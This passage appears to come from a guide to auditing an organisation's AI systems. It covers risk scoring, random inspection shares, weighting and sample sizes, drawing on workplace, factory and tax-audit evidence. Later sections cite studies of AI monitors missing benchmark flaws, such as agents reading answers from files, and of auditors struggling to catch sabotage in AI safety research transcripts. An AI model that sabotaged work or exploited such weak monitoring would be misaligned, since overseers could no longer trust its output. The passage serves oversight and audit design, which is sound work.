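Autonomy is the hardest factor to rate. An owner may say that a person approves every decision, but that person may spend only a few seconds on each. If staff have changed none of the last 5,000 outputs, either the system is excellent or they aren't really checking its work. OMB's definition of high-impact AI avoids this problem because a use can qualify with or without human oversight.

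Incident history is imperfect evidence of risk because it depends on where people have looked. The Dutch auditors describe a similar problem in fraud detection. If officials pursued one type of fraud harder in the past, that type appears more often in the data, and an algorithm trained on the data will keep finding it. A system that has been audited twice may have more recorded faults than one that has never been audited, but this doesn't show that the unaudited system is safe.

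Owners may also judge a system's risks differently from auditors. After the 2022 audit, the Dutch government asked the organisations' information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms that had failed could responsibly stay in use. The officers judged the risks sufficiently under control for the time being. They were answering a narrower question than the auditors, so both judgements can be right. But a ranking based on the officers' view would have placed these systems lower than one based on the audit. Owners who want to avoid an audit also have a reason to declare low risks.

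Owners often declare no risk rating. About half of the 433 Dutch systems had not had a proper risk assessment, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Giving such systems a middle rating would reward owners for skipping the assessment. It is better to assume a high rating until the owner supplies evidence for a lower one, and to mark in the inventory which ratings are measured and which are declared.

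### Five systems, scored by adding and by multiplying

Suppose the assessor rates five systems in the invented portfolio from 1 to 5 on three factors. For people affected, 1 means fewer than 100 a month and each further point means ten times as many, so 5 means 100,000 or more. For irreversibility, 1 means anyone can correct an error in minutes and 5 means the harm is permanent. For autonomy, 1 means a person checks every output and 5 means nobody does.

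| System | People | Irreversibility | Autonomy | Sum (rank) | Product (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that changes customers' accounts | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 (1=) | 40 (1) |
| Translation tool for the public website | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 (1=) | 25 (4) |
| Loan scoring system | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 (3) | 36 (2) |
| Job application screener | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 (4) | 27 (3) |
| Search agent that reads personnel files | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 (5) | 12 (5) |

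If auditors have time to inspect only two systems, adding the ratings selects the account agent and the translation tool, while multiplying them selects the account agent and the loan system. The translation tool drops from joint first to fourth because a low rating on one factor reduces a product much more than a sum.

Multiplying risk factors is closer to how harm arises than adding them. The expected harm from a system is roughly the number of people it affects, times the chance of an error for each person, times the harm an error does. If any of these is close to zero, so is the expected harm. When the factors are added, a system with a very large audience can get a high score even if its errors hardly matter.

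But multiplying the ratings is not the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. The translation tool is rated 5 for people affected and the account agent is rated 2, so multiplying treats the tool's audience as two and a half times as large, when it is at least 100 times as large. If every scale went up tenfold with each point, adding the ratings would rank systems in the same order as multiplying the real quantities. Only one of the scales here does, so neither the sum nor the product of the ratings measures expected harm.

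A bank could instead use only the highest rating for each system, which resembles how SR 26-2 treats materiality. The account agent and the translation tool would then tie at 5, and the search agent would rise from last place to tie with the loan system at 4. This method makes it harder to overlook a system with one extreme rating, but it produces many more ties. The account agent comes first or joint first under all three methods, so the assessor can inspect it without deciding which method is best.

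It is better to use real quantities where they are available. Suppose the loan system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 2% of them wrong, affecting 200 people, while the translation tool has 100,000 readers a month and misleads 5% of them, or 5,000. The loan system does more harm if one wrong loan decision is more than 25 times as bad as one misleading translation. The assessor still has to judge how much worse a wrong loan decision is, but others can see that judgement and disagree with it.

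### Ties, false precision and double counting

Totals tend to bunch in the middle. Suppose the assessor rates all 600 systems on the same three factors, and every combination of ratings is equally common. The totals run from 3 to 15, but 68% of the systems have totals from 7 to 11, and about 90 have exactly 9. People who are unsure also tend to choose the middle of a scale. If the assessor gave only ratings of 2, 3 or 4, and used each equally often, about 155 systems would have a total of 9.

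Bunching matters most at the point where the assessor runs out of time. If every combination were equally common, 48 systems would have a sum of 13 or more, and another 48 would have exactly 12. An assessor who can inspect 60 systems would have to choose 12 from the second group, which all have the same score. Choosing them at random is fairer than taking the first 12 in the spreadsheet.

Small differences between totals may mean nothing. In the five-system example, the translation tool has a 1 for irreversibility because staff can correct a web page quickly. But if one page explains how to appeal against a decision, a reader who relies on a wrong translation could miss the deadline. If the assessor raises the rating to 2 for this reason, the product doubles from 25 to 50 and the tool moves from fourth place to first. When one debatable point can move a system this far, an assessor who reports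 it as "ranked fourth" is claiming more than they know. The assessor can change each uncertain rating by one point and sort the list again to see which systems keep their places.

Double counting happens when two factors measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the assessor adds a fourth factor, the number of outputs a month, and each system gets the same rating for it as for people affected. The products become 144 for the loan system, 125 for the translation tool, 81 for the job screener and 80 for the account agent. The agent falls from first place to fourth, although the assessor has learned nothing new about any of the systems. Permissions and autonomy can overlap in the same way and push agents too far up the list. If two factors nearly always rise and fall together, the assessor should drop one or give each half the weight.

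### Systems that depend on one another

Scoring systems one at a time can hide the risk that passes between them. For example, one of the 450 low-stakes tools might summarise applicants' letters for the staff who decide on loans. If it leaves out an applicant's new job, the applicant may not get the loan. Scored on its own, the tool would get a low score because it only summarises letters.

Legal classes can also miss such a tool. OMB notes that AI used in a high-impact process isn't itself high-impact if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. That is reasonable for a spelling checker, but less so for a tool that writes a summary staff read instead of the letter. In the EU, the Commission's draft guidelines address how to assess complex or interconnected systems, according to Finn's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*.

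A simple correction is to give each system at least the score of the most serious system that relies on its output. The summariser would then rank at least as high as the loan decisions it feeds. Similarly, the Medical Device Coordination Group prefers certifiers to assess a particular test together with the materials that laboratories use to check or calibrate it.

Shared data and shared models need a different correction, because a problem may lie in the shared source rather than in any one system. The Dutch algorithm for traffic fines, for example, takes names and addresses from the vehicle authority. The agency that sends the fines had a written agreement with the authority on service quality and regularly monitored performance and disruptions, which the court cited in explaining why the algorithm passed. If 40 of the 130 systems that decide about people used one such source, the assessor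 could list the source as a separate item in the inventory. Its rating for people affected would then cover everyone the 40 systems make decisions about, and one inspection of the source could find an error that 40 separate scores had missed.

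## How well targeted inspection works, and why to keep a random share

Ranking systems by risk is worthwhile only if inspecting the top-ranked systems achieves more than inspecting systems chosen another way. Most of the field evidence on this comes from inspections of workplaces, factories and tax returns, not AI systems. It is still relevant because those inspectors also have far more to check than they can get to, and some of them chose what to inspect partly by lottery, which makes it possible to measure what targeting adds.

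### A lottery for US safety inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of US workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that targeted inspections at workplaces with high reported injury rates. Each year it put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on a list, so software chose at random which ones they would inspect.

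Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to measure the effect of an inspection by comparing the workplaces that the software assigned to inspection with those it passed over. The software assigned 6,977 of the 16,141 listings in their sample, which covers 2001 to 2010. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

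They then used machine learning to estimate what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. This helps assessors of AI systems, because they can predict faults much more easily than they can predict how an owner will respond to an inspection.

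OSHA never tried either rule, so the doubling is an estimate, but Johnson and colleagues found similar benefits when they trained their models only on data that OSHA would have had at the time. The 9% is less certain than it looks. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a 4% reduction at the workplaces OSHA inspected. If inspections had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the funder calls the evidence "highly suggestive" but not yet strong. Part of the gap between 4% and 9% may come from workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected in a later year, which the pre-specified analysis didn't adjust for.

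The threat of inspection alone doesn't seem to have reduced injuries. Workplaces just above the cutoff for a list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. But among workplaces that were never inspected, injuries were no lower above the primary list's cutoff than below it. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so this is weak evidence about audits that owners know may come.

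Under its current rules, OSHA selects workplaces with high injury rates for inspection. Claims Journal (2025) reports that it may also select workplaces whose rates are rising or are markedly below their industry's average, and those that didn't submit their figures. An AI assessor could copy this by inspecting some of the systems whose owners report suspiciously few incidents.

### Extra random inspections of Indian factories

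In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the environmental regulator tested what happens when inspectors make more visits without choosing which factories to visit. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in their paper of the same title, report that the regulator doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

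The regulator's ordinary inspections worked better than random ones because it chose where to send them. Half of the plants got fewer than one such inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. An earlier version of the study suggests this is because the regulator mostly reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, and random inspections were less likely to reach them.

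So officials' judgement was very useful, even though the same study found that their information about pollution was poor. The experiment also shows why random inspections shouldn't be judged only by what they fix. A visit to an average plant may change nothing there, but the regulator may still learn what average plants emit.

### Tax audits and the choice of which fault to predict

A score can be good at finding one kind of fault and still direct auditors to the wrong places. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits of them. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against voter records. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

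Much of the difference arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The main IRS programme for auditing them aims to find people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. Elzayn and colleagues simulated audits with that aim and with the broader aim of finding underreported tax from any source, keeping the number of audits the same.

| How auditors choose among credit claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
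|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing what the model predicts reversed the disparity and raised the average underreporting per selected return from $5,952 to $10,164. The largest sums came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and few of them were Black.

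One reason to keep the narrower aim is cost. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, against $23 for other claimants, because most of the cheaper audits are letters asking for documents. Based on the study's averages, auditors would find roughly $150 in wrongly claimed credits per dollar of staff time under the narrow aim, but only about $30 in underreported tax under the broad one. With a fixed staff, the narrow aim could therefore bring in more. If the budget can grow, the broad aim is better, since the extra tax found per audit far exceeds the extra cost. The low cost of the letter audits is also partly misleading, because the IRS generally disallows a claim when the claimant doesn't reply, even though the claim may have been correct.

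The same thing could happen in the invented portfolio. A score that predicts only leaks of personal data would send auditors to agents that read personnel files and away from agents that make unauthorised payments. The assessor would see many findings and might conclude that the score was working.

### Waiting for complaints in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller examined this enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring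 law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 are real, the department noticed about 6% of them, so better selection of companies alone wouldn't have helped much. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

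Even with a perfect hotline, complaints would be a poor way to choose which employers to inspect. Rejected applicants can't see how a tool scored other people. An employer who illegally fails to tell candidates about a tool will probably get fewer complaints than one who obeys the law, because the candidates don't know the tool was used. Complaints are worth following up, but a lack of them is weak evidence that an employer is complying.

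### How a score confirms itself

An assessor learns about faults only in the systems that somebody inspects. Elzayn and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. In their case, nobody knows how much tax a person underreported unless the IRS audited that person. If an assessor trains a risk score on past findings and uses it to choose the next inspections, those inspections produce the findings that train the next score. The Dutch auditors described one such loop when they warned about fraud data.

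Suppose hiring systems and lending systems are equally likely to be faulty, at 10% each. In the first year, the assessor inspects 30 hiring systems and 10 lending systems, and finds three faults in hiring and one in lending. A score based on the number of past faults makes hiring look three times as risky, so the assessor keeps the same split the next year and finds about the same number of faults in each group. The assessor could repeat this for years and take each year's results as proof that the score is right.

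Using the fault rate instead of the number of faults removes that mistake, since 3 in 30 and 1 in 10 are the same rate, but it doesn't remove the loop. The chance that none of the 10 lending systems has a fault is about one in three. If that happens, lending gets a score near zero, the assessor stops inspecting it, and no later result can correct the score. If lending had looked too risky by chance, the assessor would have inspected more of it and soon found out, so underestimates of risk tend to last longer than overestimates.

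### A random share, and how to weight the results

The remedy is to keep a random share, which is the part of the audit budget spent on items drawn at random, whatever their risk score. The IRS has long done this through its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train some of the scores that select other audits. Elzayn and colleagues could compare the two aims only because they had nearly 72,000 of these random audits.

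IRS staff check a randomly chosen return almost line by line, whereas most other audits cover a few issues. The fuller check costs more, but a random inspection limited to the fault the score predicts couldn't reveal other faults. For the same reason, an AI assessor should check randomly chosen systems for every kind of fault.

The assessor then can't simply add up the results, because the systems had very different chances of selection. Suppose the assessor has time to inspect 60 of the 600 systems, and takes the 50 with the highest scores and 10 drawn at random from the other 550.

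| Stratum | Systems | Inspected | Chance of selection | Weight | Faulty systems found | Estimated faulty systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| The rest | 550 | 10 | 10/550 | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| All | 600 | 60 | | | 16 | 70 |

The inspections found faults in 16 of 60 systems, or 27%, which overstates the rate for the portfolio. Each system drawn at random from outside the top 50 had a 1 in 55 chance of selection, so it represents 55 systems. The 15 faulty systems in the top 50 and the one in the random draw therefore give an estimated 15 + 55 = 70 faulty systems, or about 12% of the portfolio. Most of these are outside the top 50, even though the score works well and systems in the top 50 are three times as likely to be faulty as the rest.

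This method is called inverse-probability weighting, or Horvitz-Thompson estimation. If yᵢ is 1 when system i is faulty and 0 when it isn't, and pᵢ is its chance of selection, the estimated number of faulty systems is the sum of yᵢ/pᵢ over the systems inspected. A faulty system is selected with probability pᵢ and adds 1/pᵢ when it is, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average, however good or bad the risk score is.

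Weighting works only if the assessor knows every pᵢ and none is zero. With no random share, the 550 systems would have had no chance of selection, and weighting could not have accounted for the 55 faulty ones among them. Systems inspected because of a complaint or an auditor's hunch have no known selection probability. The simplest solution is to put them in the top stratum before the random draw, with a weight of 1, so that they represent only themselves. Weighting also can't correct for faults that reviewers overlook or systems missing from the list.

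The drawback is that the estimate is very uncertain, because so much depends on ten systems. It would have been 15 if none of the ten had been faulty, and 125 if two had been. If the true total is 70, the estimate would typically be off by about 50.

### How large the random share should be

Each random inspection replaces a targeted one that would probably have found more. Duflo and colleagues put the ratio of targeted to random findings at three to one for Indian factories. In a simulation of US tax audits in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), audits of the returns with the highest predictions found 3.4 times as much tax as random audits. If a random inspection finds a third as much as a targeted one, making 10% of inspections random reduces findings by about 7%, and making 30% random reduces them by about 20%.

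Random inspections also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation, 53% of random audits led to no real change in the tax due, compared with 37% of audits with the highest predictions. Inspecting an AI system takes up its owners' time, since they have to answer questions and produce logs, but that is easier to justify than freezing a family's tax refund.

The case for a larger random share is strongest when past findings are a poor guide to current risk. The OSHA study notes that a bad injury record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is dangerous today. AI systems can change faster than factories. A supplier may replace the model inside a system overnight, and a score trained on last year's inspections then no longer describes the current system.

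Random inspections can also catch new kinds of fault that the score cannot predict. Suppose an update introduces such a fault into 5% of the 550 lower-ranked systems. Ten random inspections of these systems have about a 40% chance of including at least one faulty system, and thirty have nearly an 80% chance. Random inspections on this scale offer little protection against rare faults, as in the earlier example of one faulty system among 600.

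A modest increase in the random share can leave the number of faulty systems found almost unchanged, because it replaces the least promising targeted inspections. In the example with 60 inspections, suppose the assessor inspects the top 40 systems instead of the top 50 and draws 20 at random from the other 560. If two of the ten systems dropped from the top group were faulty, the expected number of faulty systems found falls only from 16 to 15. The typical error in the estimated total falls from about 50 to under 40.

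The number of random inspections matters more than the percentage. A tenth of 6,000 inspections is 600, which is plenty for a good estimate, but a tenth of 60 is only six, which is too few. For a small audit of systems that nobody has inspected before, a random share of a fifth to a third seems reasonable, though this is a judgement because neither the factory experiment nor the tax simulation involved AI systems. The assessor can reduce the share if several rounds of random inspections show that the lower-ranked systems are in better condition. Some inspections should always be random, partly because this makes the audit harder to game.

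### Bandit methods

Statisticians study this trade-off as the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces many machines with unknown payouts, and each pull gives both money and information. A gambler who always plays the machine that looks best avoids spending pulls on machines that look worse, but may never discover a better one. Bandit methods are rules for dividing pulls between machines that look good and machines the gambler knows little about.

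Henderson and colleagues tested several such rules on results from the IRS's random audits of 2006 to 2014. Each year, a rule selected 600 returns from more than 10,000 and was then given the amount of tax that the audit of each had found. The goals were to find tax and to estimate the average underreporting among all the returns. Every rule selected returns at random for the first two years, because audit results arrive late.

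| Rule | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Bonus for uncertain predictions | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Bias here is how far off the estimate was on average over 20 repetitions, and spread is how much it varied between them. Selecting only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, although its lead over every rule except random selection was within the margin of error. It did well partly because the predictions were so inexact that the rule picked many ordinary returns by accident and learned from them. Henderson and colleagues caution that this accidental selection may not be enough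 in a larger population.

The 10% random share, known as epsilon-greedy in the bandit literature, cut the bias of the estimate by more than half and cost about 5% of the tax. The estimate came from a model trained on all the audits, targeted and random. An estimate made by weighting the random audits alone would be unbiased in theory, but with only about 60 of them a year, its spread was 37.4%.

Adaptive bin sampling, proposed by Henderson and colleagues, combines targeted and random selection in a single draw instead of splitting the budget between them. It sorts tax returns into bins by predicted underreporting, draws more often from the higher bins, and picks at random within each bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the assessor can weight the results as in the example with 600 systems. The assessor can also adjust how strongly the draw favours the high bins, and can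 set a minimum chance of selection for the low ones so that no single finding gets a very large weight.

The best choice of estimate depends on its purpose. With a bias of 6.1% and a spread of 7.5%, the epsilon-greedy estimate was typically about 10% from the truth, while the nearly unbiased one was typically about 25% away. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. Their position makes practical sense for AI systems because a model's bias can change when the systems change, and the assessor may not notice, whereas the spread of a weighted estimate can be calculated from the sample itself. An assessor who only wants a rough internal figure could reasonably prefer the model's estimate.

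Adding a bonus for uncertain predictions, to encourage exploration, worked poorly here. The rule selected more people with very high incomes, whose results vary a lot however many of them the IRS audits, and it found no more tax. It did not distinguish returns that were poorly understood from returns that were inherently unpredictable. An agent whose behaviour varies widely from run to run could likewise keep attracting inspections long after the assessor had learned what there was to learn about it.

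## Deciding how many items to inspect

A random sample of 60 systems from a portfolio of 600 will almost certainly include a faulty one if 30 are faulty, but probably won't if only one is. The number of items an assessor needs to inspect therefore depends mostly on how rare a fault the audit has to find. The accuracy of the reviewers and whether the items are separate pieces of evidence also matter a good deal, while the size of the portfolio matters much less than people tend to expect.

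### The number needed to find one fault

Let p be the share of items with a fault. A randomly drawn item is sound with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants a probability C of drawing at least one faulty item needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

and the assessor rounds up. For C = 95% and p = 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, or 59 items. The table adds the reading time for agent transcripts at 30 minutes each.

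| Fault rate | Items needed at 95% | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 |

A shortcut called the "rule of three" gives nearly the same numbers. It sets n at about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. An assessor who inspects n items and finds no faults can also use the rule to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3/n. For 300 transcripts with no faults, that limit is 1%. "95% confident" means that if the rate were 1% or more, 300 transcripts would all be free of faults at most 5% of the time.

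Raising the confidence level usually adds fewer items to an inspection than looking for much rarer faults. At a fault rate of 5%, going from 95% to 99% confidence takes 90 items instead of 59. Looking for a fault that is ten times rarer, at the same confidence, takes about ten times as many items.

Good systems can often fail a test that requires a sample with no faults. If the true fault rate is 1%, a sample of 59 will contain at least one fault 45% of the time, and the assessor won't be able to conclude that the rate is below 5%. A larger sample can allow for some faults: finding at most one in 93 items, or at most two in 124, supports the same conclusion as finding none in 59. The assessor has to choose one of these plans before looking at any results.

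All these numbers assume that every item has the same chance of selection, so a sample that favours risky items needs a different calculation.

### Small groups and fixed percentages

The formula treats the population as unlimited. In a small group, each sound item the assessor removes raises the share of faulty ones among those left, so fewer draws are enough. If a group of N items contains D faulty ones, a good approximation is

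n ≈ (1 − (1 − C)^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2).

For 30 faulty systems among 600, this gives 0.095 × 585.5 = 55.6, or 56 systems.

| Items in the group | Faulty items at 5% | Items needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 600 | 30 | 56 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 58 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 59 |

The International Plant Protection Convention, which sets rules for inspecting shipments of plants, makes the same correction. Its *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) has a separate appendix on sample sizes for small lots.

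The correction can save a lot of work when faults are rare. If 0.1% of the month's 2,000 agent runs are faulty, that is two runs, and the assessor needs to read 1,553 transcripts instead of 2,995. But the smaller sample supports a conclusion only about those 2,000 runs. To predict how the agents will behave next month, the assessor needs the uncorrected formula.

The table also shows why a fixed percentage is a poor rule. Inspecting 10% of each group would mean inspecting two of the 20 agents, which is far too few, and 5,000 of the 50,000 decisions, many more than this purpose requires. The EU's 15% rule for medical devices also selects too few items from small groups. If two devices in a group of 40 are faulty, the six the certifier examines will include at least one of them only 28% of the time.

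Many US states set a fixed percentage of vote counts to check. Dopp (2009), in *Checking election outcome accuracy*, examined a rule of hand-counting 3% of precincts, which is 15 in a contest with 500. In a landslide, where nobody doubts the result, so many precincts must be wrong to change the winner that 15 random ones will almost certainly include one of them. In a close contest, errors in a handful of precincts can be enough to change the winner, and the chance that the sample includes one of those can be below 10%.

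### When reviewers miss faults

If reviewers detect a faulty item with probability s (their sensitivity), a random item leads to a finding with probability p × s, so the assessor uses p × s in the formula in place of p. At a 5% fault rate and a sensitivity of 0.5, the effective rate is 2.5%, and the sample increases from 59 to 119 items. IPPC treats the "efficacy of detection" as a standard input to the calculation, alongside the confidence level.

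In a small group, a larger sample may not be enough to find a fault reliably. If one of 20 agents is faulty and reviewers notice the fault 70% of the time, examining all 20 finds it with probability 70%, and only better review can raise that figure.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to test agents. A benchmark is flawed if, for example, the agent can find the answer in a file instead of doing the work. The researchers calculated how many transcripts they would need to review to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% show a given flaw. Using what they called conservative assumptions, that people notice 80% of flaws and AI monitors 50%, they arrived at about 75 transcripts for people and 120 for monitors.

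Mohl and colleagues assume no false alarms in their calculation, because people check every flagged transcript before it counts as a finding. They point out that without this check, the false alarm rate limits what the audit can show. A monitor that wrongly flags 10% of sound transcripts will flag about 12 out of 120 even if the task set is flawless, so its flags alone can't show that the flaw rate is below 5%, however many transcripts it reads.

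They also measured how well monitors built on two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did against human judgement.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity | Sensitivity if either flags | False alarms if either flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can get at the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 20% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 13% |
| Answer is easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% | 17% |
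| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% | 17% |

Five of the eight single-model figures are below 50%, so the 50% assumption wasn't conservative. At a sensitivity of 17%, the assessor would need 351 transcripts instead of 119. Newer, stronger models may do better. But the human reviewers who supplied the right answers probably missed some flaws too, which would make the monitors look better than they are.

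In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested AI-assisted human auditors on harder material, with 90 minutes per transcript. To flag 51% of the flawed transcripts, the auditors also had to flag 31% of the sound ones.

Measuring sensitivity takes more work than using it. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement needs about 100 confirmed faults, which means reading around 1,000 transcripts if 10% are faulty. Although they deliberately read more of the flagged transcripts, they confirmed only 62, 20, 19 and 10 cases of the four flaws, respectively. The 17% sensitivity estimate for broken tools could be anywhere from 0% to 46%.

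Planting faults takes less work than other ways of testing reviewers, but the planted faults have to be realistic. While developing their monitors, Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the answers to their tasks. The monitors nearly always flagged the runs in which agents had been told to reveal that they had the answer. Without that instruction, agents rarely made this clear in the transcript, and some ignored the answer and did the task honestly.

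An average sensitivity can also hide faults that reviewers never catch. If reviewers catch every case of one common fault and no case of another, their average sensitivity might be 50%. A sample of 119 would then be large enough to find the first fault, but reviewers would miss the second even in a sample of 119,000. Sensitivity is therefore worth measuring separately for each kind of fault that matters.

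### Seventeen audits of what people understand

The same formula appears in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), a proposal for auditing people's understanding of AI-written work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. People may approve work they haven't understood. Under the proposal, independent auditors would pick pieces of research work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible.

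The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. For every important aspect, at least one of them must show that they understood it adequately when they did the work. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers can't do that yet. If the work fails, the company must pause any release that depends on it until the contributors have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

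The proposal by Bodkin and colleagues mainly aims to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If 25% of all contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01, rounded up). Bodkin and colleagues call that a modest budget for three months. The same chance of detection requires 44 audits if the failure rate is 10%, and 90 if it is 5%.

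Seventeen audits are less likely to detect a less severe loss of understanding. At a failure rate of 5%, they find a failure only 58% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues say that auditors then need to rely on warning signs, such as code that people hardly reviewed. Their figures also assume that an audit never passes someone who doesn't understand the work. If audits catch only 70% of such cases, auditors need 24 audits instead of 17.

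Auditors may cancel an audit during preparation if they see good evidence that people understood the work, but they must carry out any audit that the policy requires them to select at random. This exception is sensible because dropping random audits that look safe would make the sample unusable for estimating how often contributions fail.

A single failure is weak evidence of a widespread problem. In a healthy organisation where only 2% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 29% chance of finding at least one failure. Under the proposal, a failure triggers closer scrutiny, which is reasonable, but the assessor also needs a rule for how much more to inspect and when to stop.

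### Logs from one system, systems on one model

An assessor may find it convenient to choose 50 systems and read 20 logs from each. This makes 1,000 logs, but logs from the same system tend to have the same faults, so the twentieth adds less than the first. Let r be the correlation between logs within a system. It is 0 if two logs from one system are no more alike than logs from different systems, and 1 if every log in a system has the fault or none does. For m logs per system, n logs carry as much information as

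n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With m = 20 and r = 0.2, it is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 logs are worth about 208. If none of them has a fault, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.4% instead of 0.3%. This is a cautious approximation, because the design effect applies strictly to estimates of a rate. IPPC also deals separately with pests that cluster within a shipment.

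Reading more logs from the same 50 systems hardly helps. At r = 0.2, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 50/0.2 = 250 independent logs. Reading two logs from each of 500 systems, for the same total of 1,000, is equivalent to reading 833 independent logs. The drawback is that a reviewer has to learn how 500 systems work instead of 50.

Systems that share a base model can form a cluster in the same way. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI agents get the same forecasting questions wrong. For agents on the same model, errors had a correlation of 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. For agents on different models, the correlation was 0.40, and ten were equivalent to 2.2.

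Using different developers' models may help even less than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The two studies measured errors differently, which may explain part of the gap. Both gave every model the same questions. A loan system and a translation tool do different work, so their errors are probably less correlated even if they run on the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines developer, base architecture and model size as possible predictors of correlated errors, and an assessor could record all three in the inventory.

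Whether a shared base model matters depends on how the assessor draws the sample. A random sample of 60 from the full list of 600 systems supports valid conclusions about those 600, whatever models they run on. The assessor could instead save time by choosing three base models and examining 20 systems on each. If results from systems on the same model have a correlation of 0.2, those 60 systems provide about as much information as 12 or 13 drawn at random. The assessor would also miss anything specific to the other models.

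Even the random draw provides little evidence about the future if many systems depend on one supplier. If 400 of the 600 run on the same model and the supplier replaces it, the evidence about all 400 goes out of date at once.

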